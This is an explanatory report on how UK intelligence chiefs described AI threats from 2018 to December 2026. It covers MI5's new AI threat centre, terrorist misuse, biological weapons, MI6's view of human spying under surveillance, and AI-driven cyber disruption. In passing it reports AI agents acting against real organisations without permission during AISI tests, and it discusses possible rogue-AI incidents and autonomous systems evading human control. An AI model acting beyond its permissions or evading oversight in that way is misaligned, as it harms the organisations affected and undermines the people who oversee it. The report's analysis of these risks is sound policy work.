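McCallum gave his next threat update at Thames House on 13 October 2026, two months after AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during its tests. He announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) inside MI5, said the service had caught terrorists trying to use AI, and said the misuse of AI for biological weapons worried him most. He also described AI as a possible adversary in its own right.

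Much of the speech again dealt with hostile states and terrorists. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported McCallum as saying that MI5 was devoting more resources to state threats than it had during the Cold War, and that its state-threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade. But AI was much more prominent in the headlines than in 2025, when most of the main reports led with something else. CNN's headline included it, as did CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* was among the exceptions.

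### Hacking and propaganda

McCallum said AI was already "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", according to Reuters. CNN's account of the speech mentions only one cyber attack, on Polish energy infrastructure, as an example of Russian "hybrid warfare", and does not connect it with AI.

The word "contest" matters because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, a hacker can use it to break in, or the hospital's engineers can repair it first. CNN shortened the remark to say that AI was "already supercharging" some threats, which leaves out the defenders.

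McCallum also said AI could tailor propaganda to individuals. Reuters lists this among the things AI is already doing, while *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as something AI can do. The difference matters when counting cases. Extremist groups used to send everyone the same video. With a language model, they could offer friendship to a lonely teenager, write to an angry one about a grievance, and keep both conversations going for weeks.

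Public evidence shows that extremists use AI for propaganda of the older, broadcast kind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*, the extremism specialist Farah Pandith cites a video that supporters of Islamic State made after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. It shows an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues. The video was not personalised, and nobody knows how many viewers it persuaded.

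McCallum was sceptical about the effect of some earlier propaganda. That week the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had talked on a podcast about Russian influence on the 2016 Brexit referendum. McCallum said that Russian trolls "didn't appear to do all that much at various points over the years" and would be delighted to be back on the front pages. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, calls this the closest he has seen a head of MI5 come to publicly rebuking a serving Prime Minister. AI will help the trolls' successors a lot if the earlier trolls failed because they wrote too little or in bad English, but much less if they failed because strangers on the internet rarely change anyone's vote.

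### Terrorists who turned to AI for help

McCallum's firmest claim about AI concerned attack planning. He said MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. A year earlier he had said only that would-be terrorists were trying to use it. "Caught" means that MI5 had particular people in mind, which made his claim as firm as the one the head of the FBI had made at Stanford in 2023.

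Press accounts do not include the number of cases, the beliefs of the people involved or what they asked for. The word "seeking" also leaves open whether AI helped them. A chatbot may have refused to answer, given them a bad plan, or offered advice they could have found with an hour's searching. The claim is good evidence that terrorists want to use AI, but weak evidence that AI has made them more dangerous.

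MI5 can also count only the people it catches. Adler, who worked alongside the service on and off for 20 years, argues that it stops most far-right plots because the plotters are active online, where investigators can spot them early. Someone who plans an attack with a commercial chatbot may leave a similar trail, since the company can keep a record of the conversation, but running a downloaded model at home leaves no company record. MI5's cases could therefore include a disproportionate number of careless plotters.

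McCallum added that AI-enabled drones brought "a new twist". Defenders can jam the radio link that usually connects an ordinary drone to its pilot, but a drone that steers itself or recognises its own target can carry on without one. McCallum did not quite say that MI5 had caught someone with such a drone, though a listener might have thought so because, in the sentence as Adler quotes it, the drones come directly after the terrorists who were looking for AI's help. CNN reports that he accused Russia of trying to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone full of explosives, but does not say that the drone used AI. On the published evidence, AI-enabled drones are among the dangers he expected.

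### Biological weapons

His greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons, or even to create new pathogens (organisms, such as viruses, that cause disease). He said AI could "change the stakes". CNN and Constantin both make clear that he was describing something that had not happened yet.

He may have ranked this danger first because it could kill so many people. A contagious disease, unlike a bomb, can harm people far from where it is released. The ranking doesn't show how likely he thought such an attack was.

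To carry out a biological attack, a terrorist would have to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it, keep it infectious and find a way to expose people to it. AI can help most where the obstacle is a lack of information. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian*, as Constantin reports, that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remained big barriers. She thinks AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not remove the need for it, so she is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups.

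McCallum also feared that, without effective "guardrails" from governments, AI could make "comparatively low sophistication actors" more capable, CNN reports. He seems to have meant AI misuse in general, but applied to biology, his remark raises the main disagreement, over whether a beginner with good instructions and a patient tutor can do the practical work.

Tests by AISI give some support to each side. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that the institute found models were getting better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells, and many laboratories design them routinely. The models' difficulty with this task fits Lentzos's point that knowing the answers is only part of the job, but it may not last,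 given how quickly models improved in AISI's software tests.

McCallum's two examples also differ in difficulty. An amateur who wants to use a known pathogen can at least follow what others have done. Creating a new one takes original research, and Lentzos's argument is much stronger there, because a person who can't tell a good design from a useless one gains little from having many designs.

The physical barriers hinder the attacker and also help MI5, because each time someone buys equipment or asks a supplier for a sample, another person has a chance to notice and report it. AI could remove some of those chances. A plotter who would once have had to recruit a microbiologist, who might go to the police, might ask a model instead.

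McCallum's reference to "guardrails" in 2026 was new to his speeches. In 2025 he did not call for limits on what AI companies build. The word could cover anything from a requirement to test models before release to checks on people who order DNA, and he did not propose a law. But he presented part of the danger as dependent on what governments do about the technology, which MI5 cannot settle by finding more suspects.

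### An actor "smarter than we are"

Reuters reports that McCallum also presented AI as a risk in itself. He said human history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" and is "capable of out-thinking us".

In 2025 he warned about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. A system could do that without being especially clever, for instance by working too fast for anyone to follow. In 2026 he spoke about intelligence itself, which is a harder problem for a security service because its work depends on outwitting people. Surveillance works when the suspect does not notice it, and an undercover officer needs the suspect to believe a false story. Neither technique would be much use against an opponent that reasoned better than the officers.

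Security officials normally use the word "actor" for states, terrorist groups and criminals. By applying it to AI, McCallum included AI among MI5's possible opponents, whereas he had previously treated it mostly as something opponents use.

The remark also brought him closer to the peers who had overstated his views in January by linking them to superintelligence. Most people use that term to mean something close to an actor that can out-think human beings. But he was describing a lack of experience, and he did not say that such an AI existed or when it might. The remark also does not support the peers' claim that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

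The remark was about ability and did not address what a more intelligent system would try to do, which is the subject of alignment research. If developers solved that problem, a system's intelligence would be mostly an advantage, but otherwise it would make their mistakes harder to correct. MI5 has no special expertise in this field and depends on the companies and AISI for much of the evidence about it.

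On the day of the speech, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light. Constantin quotes its answer as "I cannot assure the committee". Companies hold most of the records of such incidents, so an intelligence service that wants to know how often AI systems exceed their instructions will have to rely heavily on what the companies look for and choose to disclose.

### What the new centre is for

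AITAC is part of MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that it will do this through "all-source" assessments. Its analysts can therefore combine secret intelligence with public information and technical evidence.

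Suppose a small extremist group boasts online that a chatbot has taught it to make a biological weapon. AISI's scientists could judge whether current models can give that sort of help. The National Crime Agency might know whether anyone had sold the group equipment, and MI5 might know that its three members share a flat and have no laboratory. Somebody has to combine what each organisation knows before a minister decides what to do.

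Constantin reports that this is the third such centre at MI5, after those for terrorism and state threats. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, set up in 2003, is the best guide to how AITAC might work. Its analysts set the national terrorism threat level independently of ministers. When McCallum said in the speech that a terrorist attack was "highly likely", he was using the official definition of "severe", the second highest of five levels. A similar scale for AI would be much harder to construct, because terrorism analysts can compare new plots with decades of earlier ones, while on McCallum's own account there is no precedent for an AI system that out-thinks people.

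When journalists asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", where different departments might otherwise offer competing views. Ministers have good reason to want that, since a department that promotes investment in AI and one that plans for emergencies could easily read the same test results differently. But a single version can be wrong, as it was in 2002, when British intelligence agreed that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Since experts disagree so widely about AI, an assessment that sets out where the analysts disagree would serve ministers better.

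AISI already tests models and the NCSC assesses cyber threats. AITAC's analysts can add knowledge of who wants to use AI for harm and how close they are to being able to do so. The boundaries are less clear in practice, since either AITAC or the NCSC could assess how criminals will use AI to hack companies. Published accounts of the launch contain no information on which body would have the final say, and no figures for AITAC's staff or budget.

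MI5 is not obviously the right home for work on loss of control. The service is good at judging whether a threat is credible, and McCallum drew on that reputation when he said that, after 30 years of hearing about threats of all sorts, "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation". But nearly all of those threats came from people. Skill at telling serious plotters from boastful ones should transfer well to terrorists who use chatbots, but it is less useful for judging whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is a harmless fault or an early sign of something worse. For that, AITAC will need the AISI specialists at least as much as MI5's own investigators.

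### How the claims changed in a year

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 | Case seen or danger expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | States use AI to "sharpen" their attacks | AI is "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders | Already happening, with no AI case in the press accounts |
| Propaganda | Terrorists try to use AI for it; states use AI to manipulate elections | AI can tailor it to each person | Unclear, because reports differ |
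| Planning attacks | Would-be terrorists "already try" to use AI for reconnaissance | MI5 has caught terrorists trying to improve reconnaissance and methods | Cases seen, with no details |
| Drones | Absent from the passage on AI | AI-enabled drones add "a new twist" | Apparently expected |
| Biological weapons | "Weapons research", of no stated kind | The misuse that concerns him most | Expected |
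| AI as a danger in itself | Autonomous systems "may evade" human control | People have never faced an actor that can out-think them | Expected |
| Official response | MI5, GCHQ and AISI are "thinking deeply" | MI5 has a dedicated centre | Announced |

The biggest change in McCallum's claims about misuse was that they became more specific. In 2025 he mentioned weapons research in passing, and a year later he named the kind of weapon he feared. He also talked about people MI5 had caught, having earlier spoken of terrorists' attempts in general. However, he had been more definite about elections in 2025, when he said that states were using AI to manipulate them.

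He used stronger words about AI as a danger in itself, but reported no new intelligence. The incident at AISI in August had changed the public evidence in the meantime. That may be enough to explain the new tone, but a wish to justify a new centre could also have contributed.

### Two critics

Pandith welcomed the attention to AI and thought AITAC made sense. She noted that extremist groups need little more than an internet connection to produce highly personalised material. But she complained that McCallum had made only passing references to "polarizing algorithms" and to what they show teenagers in their bedrooms. In her view, algorithms, deepfakes and social media echo chambers are driving a new era of radicalisation, and governments have done far too little to understand how it affects young minds.

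This criticism concerns AI, though an older kind. The software that picks the next video on a social media site typically learns from what users have watched, and it reaches far more teenagers than any terrorist using a chatbot. If it keeps showing more extreme material to a boy who lingers on extreme material, it could do a great deal of unintended harm.

Anadolu reports that McCallum did describe a recent investigation into a 13-year-old right-wing extremist in Britain, which produced information that helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack. Pandith knew of the case and still thought McCallum had understated the problem. In his defence, enforcing the rules for social media companies is the job of Ofcom, the communications regulator, rather than MI5. It is also hard to tell how far an algorithm radicalises teenagers and how far it shows extremist material to those already looking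 for it. But McCallum was willing to talk about guardrails for AI, so he could have said more about the systems that teenagers already use every day.

Adler was less impressed, saying the update read like "the script of a spy movie". McCallum had specifically disclaimed Hollywood scenarios the year before. Adler also pointed out that MI5, besides defending the state, has to fight for its survival in a "cutthroat public spending environment". A service in that position has an interest in new threats, especially ones that call for a new centre. That is a reason to ask for evidence but not to dismiss the warning, because the same suspicion applies to every threat MI5 describes, including those that later prove real.

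UnHerd ran his article under a headline that called MI5 "woefully underprepared" for the next foreign terror threat. Outsiders cannot easily test that charge where AI is concerned. They would need to know how many people at AITAC understand the technology well enough to question an AI laboratory's test results, and whether the centre can keep those people when AI companies pay far more than the civil service.

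## MI6 chiefs on AI and the future of human spying, 2021 to 2025

The chiefs of MI6 spoke mainly about how AI was changing spying, whereas McCallum had focused on what it might do to the country. Sir Richard Moore gave speeches in London in November 2021, Prague in July 2023 and Istanbul in September 2025. His successor, Blaise Metreweli, gave her first in London on 15 December 2025. In these speeches, they argued that new technology, including AI, makes spying harder and human agents more valuable.

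### An argument older than ChatGPT

Sir Alex Younger, Moore's predecessor, had made both halves of the argument at the University of St Andrews in December 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. "Even in an era of artificial intelligence you need human intelligence," he said in *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, and he expected it to become more important as the world grew more complex. He also warned that the data age posed a "potentially existential challenge" to the traditional methods of a secret service. The view his successors inherited may be sound, or it may be one that any head of MI6 would find comfortable whatever the technology could do.

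Moore's 2021 speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies dealt more with the difficulty. Silicon UK's *MI6 Boss Calls For Greater Co-operation With Tech Sector* reports him saying there was no longer such a thing as "an analogue intelligence operation", because the people MI6 spies on have lives online. HSToday quotes his aim of working undetected "everywhere within the worldwide surveillance web". He said MI6 needed its secret human relationships more than ever, according to ThePrint's *UK's MI6 to be 'more open to stay secret', says chief*, but he attributed this to a more contested world and the rise of China. He presented AI chiefly as one of the technologies that Britain's adversaries were "pouring money and ambition" into mastering.

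Moore linked AI to the value of human agents in Prague, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. He said in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023* that some people had asked whether AI would put services like his out of business. He thought the opposite was more likely. As AI trawled "the ocean of open source", meaning information that anyone can obtain, the secrets it could not reach would become more valuable.

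In his farewell, *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, Moore said less about AI than before, mentioning it only a few times in passing. He still closed on human intelligence, and he described how espionage had changed during his career, from a world of "multiple passports" to one of "ubiquitous surveillance".

Three months later Metreweli made many of the same points. In a guest commentary for RUSI, *Is the UK About to See SOE Reborn?*, Dan Lomas wrote that she had "echoed her predecessors" on human intelligence and technology, and the texts support him. Metreweli said MI6 would use AI to "augment, not replace" human skills, and Moore had used nearly the same words in Prague about his officers' judgement. Her main theme, human agency, was also in the Prague speech, where Moore called MI6 "dedicated to preserving human agency".

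### How surveillance exposes a spy

An intelligence officer abroad often needs cover, a false identity that explains why she is there. The BBC's report on the 2021 speech, *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief*, explained that face recognition and biometrics (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints) have made false identities much harder to use in hostile countries. The difficulties begin at the airport, according to Cunliffe's (2021) study of Russia and China, *Hard target espionage in the information era*.

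Suppose an officer flies to Beijing as Anna, a sales manager. China began fingerprinting foreign travellers in 2017, so the border system stores her prints under that name. If she returns three years later as Claire, a tax adviser, the system can match her fingerprints to Anna's. Cunliffe quotes an American officer who calls this "one and done", because the prints stay linked to the first name. The journalist Gordon Corera recalls in Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6* that Sir Mansfield Cumming, MI6's first chief, used to put on a toupee and a false moustache and pick up a fake passport.

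Diplomatic cover avoids part of the problem, since Russia and China do not collect biometrics when they issue diplomatic visas. But border officials can still take a diplomat aside for extra checks, sometimes for slight reasons. One CIA officer suspected officials had picked him out because he was dressed too casually for someone with a diplomatic passport.

Those checks may cover the traveller's past. A real sales manager of 40 has usually left years of traces online, such as an old job profile and photographs from a colleague's wedding. If Anna has none, or they all date from the same month, the official has reason to be suspicious. A chatbot could write ten years of posts for her in an afternoon, but it could not easily backdate them on other people's websites.

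Following a spy around a city during the Cold War took so many people that even the KGB, the Soviet security service, could not give every foreigner the same attention. Cameras alone did not solve the problem, because nobody had time to watch all the recordings. AI software can now search footage from thousands of cameras for one face or one way of walking (gait recognition). Moore described this kind of surveillance in China to an American audience in February 2026, after he had left office as MI6 chief. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Institute of National Security and Dialogue Vanderbilt host former MI6 chief* (2026) quotes him as calling the resulting degree of social control "astonishing". He added that China had sold much of the technology to other authoritarian states.

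The agent is usually in more danger than the officer, who may only face expulsion. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog gives an example in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). In 2018 someone connected to a Mexican drug cartel told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker, who watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and locations, and the city's cameras to see whom the official met. According to the FBI's case agent, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and kill some of them.

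The auditors do not mention AI in that case. Phone records, cameras and one capable criminal were enough, which suggests that much of the problem the chiefs attribute to advanced technology comes from how much data everyone leaves behind. AI makes that data easier to search and combine.

The same audit sorts the data that can expose an operation into five kinds: images and physical observation, signals from phones and other devices, payments, travel records, and online activity. Each may look innocent alone. For example, an official in a foreign ministry turns off his phone on some Thursday evenings, and a visiting consultant pays for coffee in the same district on the same Thursdays. No human watcher would connect the two, but a program that compares millions of records might, even years later. A meeting that nobody noticed at the time may therefore still expose an agent if the records are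 kept.

Meeting somewhere safer is often impossible because travel restrictions tend to keep the people with the best secrets where surveillance is heaviest. Cunliffe reports that Russia had restricted foreign travel for more than four million people in government, military and security jobs, and that serving and former members of China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, need permission to go abroad.

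Cunliffe thinks people exaggerate the danger in some places. In leaked documents, the CIA judged that border systems in Europe's Schengen area posed a "minimal identity threat" to American officers, because European governments used them for immigration and crime rather than to catch spies. In his 2021 article, Cunliffe describes Russia and China as the hard cases. Both were also among the four priorities Moore named that year, so MI6 cannot simply work elsewhere.

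Technology also helps the spies. Younger pointed out that the same mass of data had embarrassed Russian military intelligence after its officers poisoned a former spy in Salisbury in 2018. Corera notes that officers no longer need to go to cocktail parties to find possible agents, because they can study people through data and even make first contact remotely. Silent Courier, Moore's dark web portal, lets a volunteer approach MI6 without going near an embassy. But Corera writes that running an agent "still almost always requires looking them in the eye", and Cunliffe also concludes that online contact can replace only some meetings.

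### What an agent can do that a machine cannot

In Prague, Moore was most specific about the worth of agents. He said they were "never just passive collectors of information". MI6 can give an agent a task, an agent can raise a question that nobody in London knew to ask, and some agents can influence decisions inside a government or a terrorist group.

Human sources are most clearly useful for learning intentions. Satellite photographs taken before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could show tanks near the border, but not whether President Putin meant to use them. At Vanderbilt, Moore said that intercepted messages give "unparalleled, brilliant, real-time intelligence", but that a source close to a senior general also knows the discussion around them. Such a source might know that the general signed an order only to please the president and expects to cancel it within a week.

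Moore's Ukraine example does not quite prove this. In Istanbul he credited "outstanding intelligence" with exposing Russia's plans in 2022, but he did not say how much of it came from agents. He had good reason not to, since the answer could help Russian investigators. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much agents contributed to the best-known British and American intelligence success of recent years.

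The ability to notice new questions is harder to assess, because AI can also find patterns in data that nobody asked about. A human agent's advantage is access to information that was never recorded. If two ministers agree over dinner to start a secret programme, a guest at the table can tell MI6 about it before there is a budget or an email for software to find.

Moore also illustrated influence with the case of a woman codenamed ECCLESIASTIC, who penetrated German military intelligence in Lisbon for MI6 in 1944. She photographed what looked like a Top Secret British document, and the deception fooled the German high command. Her contribution depended on the Germans' trust in her. A planted file or an AI-written report might deceive someone today, but the recipient would have reason to suspect any document from an unknown source.

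Relationships can prove useful in ways no one foresaw when they began. Moore said MI6 had built a relationship with the Islamist group HTS a year or two before it overthrew Syria's President Assad in December 2024, and that this helped the British government return to the country within weeks. Metreweli gave an example from her own career, in which terrorists told officers how to defuse a bomb because they had concluded that more violence would not help. Analysis of their messages might have revealed the bomb, but someone had to persuade them to explain how to defuse it.

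Moore was franker than Metreweli about how long these advantages might last. In Prague he defined human intelligence in the age of AI as "those things that machines cannot do", and said the frontier of what machines could do would move "with startling speed". This definition makes his claim almost impossible to refute, because any part of the job that a machine learns to do stops counting as human intelligence. What remains is beyond machines by definition, but there might not be much of it.

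He also accepted that digital tools might come to predict human behaviour better than people can. That is a large concession, because knowledge of intentions is the main thing MI6 provides to ministers. If software could reliably predict what a foreign leader would do next month, an agent's view of that leader's state of mind would be less useful to the Prime Minister.

A forecast based on past behaviour is weakest when a leader does something new, which is when ministers most need a warning. An agent who learns of a decision an hour after the leader makes it does not have to predict anything. Moore instead based his case for human spying on the bond that lets one person confide in another. Many agents probably do talk to MI6 because of such a bond, but that doesn't explain why their information will remain more valuable than what a machine can work out.

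### Does more data make an agent worth more or less?

Moore uses the fishing comparison to argue that when AI makes public information easy to get, a service gains little by collecting it and needs information that others cannot get. Cunliffe reasons similarly when he says that the aims of President Xi and President Putin are probably in the minds of a select few or in heavily guarded vaults, where more public data would not help anyone reach them.

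AI does, however, answer some questions that once needed a spy. Someone who wanted to know in 1975 whether a Soviet factory was making tank engines might have had to recruit a worker there. Today commercial satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records could settle it. The more of these questions AI can answer, the fewer MI6 would need agents for, though the remaining questions might be the more important ones.

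Moore also argued that AI-made fakes raise the value of verified reports from agents and technical operations. This is persuasive as long as MI6 can tell real agents from false ones. A hostile service could use a language model to send Silent Courier hundreds of plausible offers from invented officials, each with a grievance and a sample secret. Officers would have to spend time sorting them, and surveillance has made the surest test, a long conversation in person, very dangerous. But MI6 can't ignore volunteers. The Strategist's *MI6 chief's farewell tells us how an ancient craft continues to evolve* counts Oleg Gordievsky, one of the West's most valuable Cold War agents, among them.

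Genuine agents can also be wrong. British intelligence misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002 partly because of unreliable human sources. A report from a person near power has more prestige than a spreadsheet, so its errors do more damage.

The chiefs also do not distinguish in their speeches between the value of one agent and the value of all MI6's agents together. If surveillance halves the number of agents MI6 can safely run in Beijing, each remaining agent may well become more valuable, but MI6 may know less about China. Britain would then be worse off even though both parts of the chiefs' argument were true.

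Cunliffe comes close to this conclusion. He accepts Moore and Metreweli's account of why agents matter and agrees that officers are "more essential than ever", but he doubts how well services can keep running agents. He sees "no easy resolution" to the surveillance problem and "dire implications for the value of espionage". A speaker at an October 2020 event held by The Strand Group (2020) took a milder view, saying that traditional human intelligence had become slower and more expensive in a digital world but was not impossible.

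King's College London's *HUMINT and National Security*, the notice for a panel discussion, describes a warning in an American cable that poor handling had led to the capture, jailing or killing of numerous sources. According to the cable, officers recruited aggressively without paying enough attention to their informants' safety. The organisers also asked whether cheap surveillance technology had degraded the value of human intelligence altogether. Judging by the cable, the answer depends partly on whether a service is willing to recruit fewer people and protect them better.

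The chiefs are probably right that a well-placed agent is worth more than before. Whether MI6 as a whole is also worth more depends on how many such agents it can recruit and keep alive, and no chief has published a figure.

### Why a spy chief would say so

The chief of MI6 was unlikely to say that human intelligence was becoming obsolete, because gathering it is the service's job. In 2018 Younger spoke directly to students who had never imagined themselves in MI6. In Istanbul Moore thanked successive Prime Ministers for funding the intelligence community properly "despite tough economic times". RUSI's *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), published after Moore's first speech, welcomed the new openness and observed that the agencies were increasingly promoting their own work.

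MI6 chiefs' public speeches also address agents and potential recruits. In Prague Moore invited disaffected Russians to "join hands with us", and in Istanbul he told them how to make contact. A Russian official considering the offer wants to hear that his information matters and that MI6 can protect him. Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence, and a World Between Peace and War* (2026) reports Moore's view that MI6's "great mystique" depends on agents' confidence that the service will protect their identities. A chief who explained in detail how face recognition catches agents would inform the public but also frighten off recruits.

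This interest should make readers more sceptical about the second half of the argument than the first. A chief who admits that technology threatens MI6's methods risks making the service look old-fashioned, and the BBC read the 2021 speech as perhaps "a belated admission" that MI6 might get left behind. The first half also has support from the American auditors, who had no reason to flatter MI6 and found that some people in the FBI and the CIA also called the surveillance threat "existential".

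Support for the second half comes mostly from people inside the profession. The Cipher Brief's *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World*, by a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, warmly endorses Metreweli's speech. The writer, who had worked with her, says that as the CIA's digital tools became more powerful, people were more tempted to treat their output as authoritative. CIA teams therefore designed their best systems to make users question assumptions before acting.

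That advice is useful, but it supports human judgement in making decisions, not the use of human spies to gather information. The two are easy to confuse because Metreweli used the word "human" for both. A government could insist that people make every important decision and still get all its information from satellites and intercepted messages, or it could recruit thousands of agents and let software decide which of them to believe.

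### Rivals who develop AI without restraint

Moore made his most direct statement about dangerous AI near the end of the Prague speech. He expected ministers to ask MI6 more often how hostile states were using AI in "damaging, reckless and unethical ways". He was describing future work rather than reporting a discovery, and he gave no example. He did not say that a system might escape the control of the state that built it.

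He thought China had an advantage because AI needed huge quantities of data. China had a great deal at home and had collected more abroad, he said, and its authorities were "not hugely troubled" by privacy. When China sold Covid vaccines, it often required the buyers to share their vaccination data. He cited Britain's universities, technology companies and habit of open debate as advantages on the British side.

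Moore then said that MI6 and its allies intended "to win the race to master the ethical and safe use of AI". Racing can give a country a reason to cut short its safety tests. Moore seemed aware of this conflict, since he also hoped for global coordination, which the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was promoting before the Bletchley Park summit that autumn. China's draft rules on AI stressed accuracy and objectivity. Moore said "we agree" and challenged China to put those words into practice. In 2025 he still included "secure AI" among the areas where China had a "huge and welcome role to play".

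If recklessness depends partly on what people knew and chose to ignore, human agents could help uncover it. For example, a laboratory in a hostile state might train a model that ignores instructions in tests, and its managers might order staff to delete the results. Outsiders who later examined the model might find the fault, but they would not learn that the managers knew about it. A worried engineer could tell MI6 about both.

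### Companies, code and human choices

Metreweli's speech differed most from Moore's on who holds power. She said control over advanced technologies was "shifting from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals", and spoke of algorithms becoming "as powerful as states". She did not name a company or say which algorithms she meant, but gave the example of personalised tools that could become a means of "conflict and control".

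This is awkward for a service whose traditional targets are governments and armed groups. If the most important decisions are made in company boardrooms, a spy would want sources there. But several leading AI companies are American, including the two whose models acted without permission in AISI's 2026 tests. MI6 could hardly recruit agents inside these companies without endangering its closest alliance.

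Metreweli wanted her officers to understand the technology better, and said they would become "as fluent in Python", a common programming language, "as we are in multiple other languages". She probably did not expect every officer to become a programmer, but those who can read a little code have a better chance of seeing what trail a phone app leaves, or of understanding the work of an engineer they hope to recruit. Corera says the change has not always been easy for MI6, where many staff took pride in their skill with people and left the technical side to GCHQ or to colleagues in Q's branch.

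She ended on human agency, meaning people's capacity to make choices and shape events. "The choices made by human beings still determine the shape of the world," she said, and "only people can decide which path to follow". This works well as encouragement to potential agents, but as a description of AI it is in tension with McCallum's warning two months earlier about autonomous systems that might evade human control. She quoted McCallum on openness but did not mention that warning.

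## The MI6 chief's December 2026 speech on catastrophic risk and self-improving AI

Metreweli gave her second major speech as chief of MI6 on 5 December 2026, at the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar. A year earlier, in London, she had said only people could decide which path to follow. In Doha she warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could oversee it, and asked AI developers and the Chinese government to help prevent that.

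### Autonomous tools in a time of tension

The forum's theme was trust. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) spoke of three connected forces: conflict, technology and the erosion of trust. She said the world was in "unpeace", in which countries sabotage, hack and threaten one another without declaring war. There are no settled rules for responding to such acts, so each side can easily misjudge the other's intentions. She said that if "increasingly available and autonomous tools" were added to this, "we may face unprecedented danger".

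In the speech, the danger came from combining AI tools with international tension, though Fortune put "unprecedented danger" in a headline about AI. A hacking program that acts on its own is more dangerous when its victim already expects an attack by a foreign government, because the victim may retaliate before finding out what happened.

### Chemical, biological and autonomous weapons

She said MI6 and its partner agencies were tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. One risk was that AI "might accelerate access to or the development of" chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. McCallum had said in October that biological weapons were the misuse of AI that worried him most.

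The words "access" and "development" suggest different culprits. An untrained terrorist gains access if a chatbot explains how to make a known poison, whereas a state laboratory that already has access could use AI to develop a deadlier one. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) mentions only "rogue actors" in its summary of these risks, but the words Al-Monitor quotes could also cover governments.

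Autonomous weapons are an odd addition to the list. A nerve agent works the same way whether or not AI helped to design it, whereas a drone that chooses its own target needs AI to operate. Governments also develop such drones openly, so MI6 has less to uncover.

Her wording was cautious, with "emerging", "potentially" and "might" in one sentence. "Tracking" is firmer, since MI6 must have some information to follow, but that could be only published research. Press accounts of the speech give no example of anyone having used AI to make such a weapon.

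### The forecast of cyber disruption

The MI6 chief was more certain about hacking. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, quotes her as saying that defenders had been racing in recent weeks to "patch vulnerabilities discovered by AI". She then said, "We should expect a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead."

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. The software company releases a repair, known as a patch. Hackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack any hospital that has not installed the patch. If AI finds hundreds of flaws in a month, each hospital's engineers have to install hundreds of patches quickly, and a patch they have not had time to test may crash a system. AI could therefore cause a lot of disruption even if hackers gained little from it.

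Shortly before the speech, the British government disclosed an attack on the benefits system. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI tools had enabled it. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports that some services at the Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after the attack. "AI-enabled" could mean that an agent carried out most of the attack or that a hacker used a chatbot to write a convincing email, so it is unclear how much difference AI made.

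Metreweli urged states, businesses and individuals to "act now" by following their national cyber security guidance. For most people that means installing updates promptly and using a different password for each account. She gave no date or measure for the disruption, so her forecast will be hard to check.

### Two cryptography warnings in one week

She also said AI might help people attack critical national infrastructure and the cryptography that underpins the global economy. When a customer logs in to a bank by phone, cryptography lets the phone and the bank's computer set up a shared secret key, even if a hacker can read everything sent between them. This relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. In RSA, a widely used older system, a computer multiplies two huge prime numbers, and an attacker would have to work out the primes from the result. Someone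 who found a shortcut could read private messages or forge the digital signatures that phones use to check that updates are genuine.

A powerful quantum computer could solve the problem behind RSA, so governments want organisations to move to replacements. Several of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker typically has to find the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy on squared paper but extremely hard in so many dimensions.

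On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice results found by one of its internal Claude models. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to those standards. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

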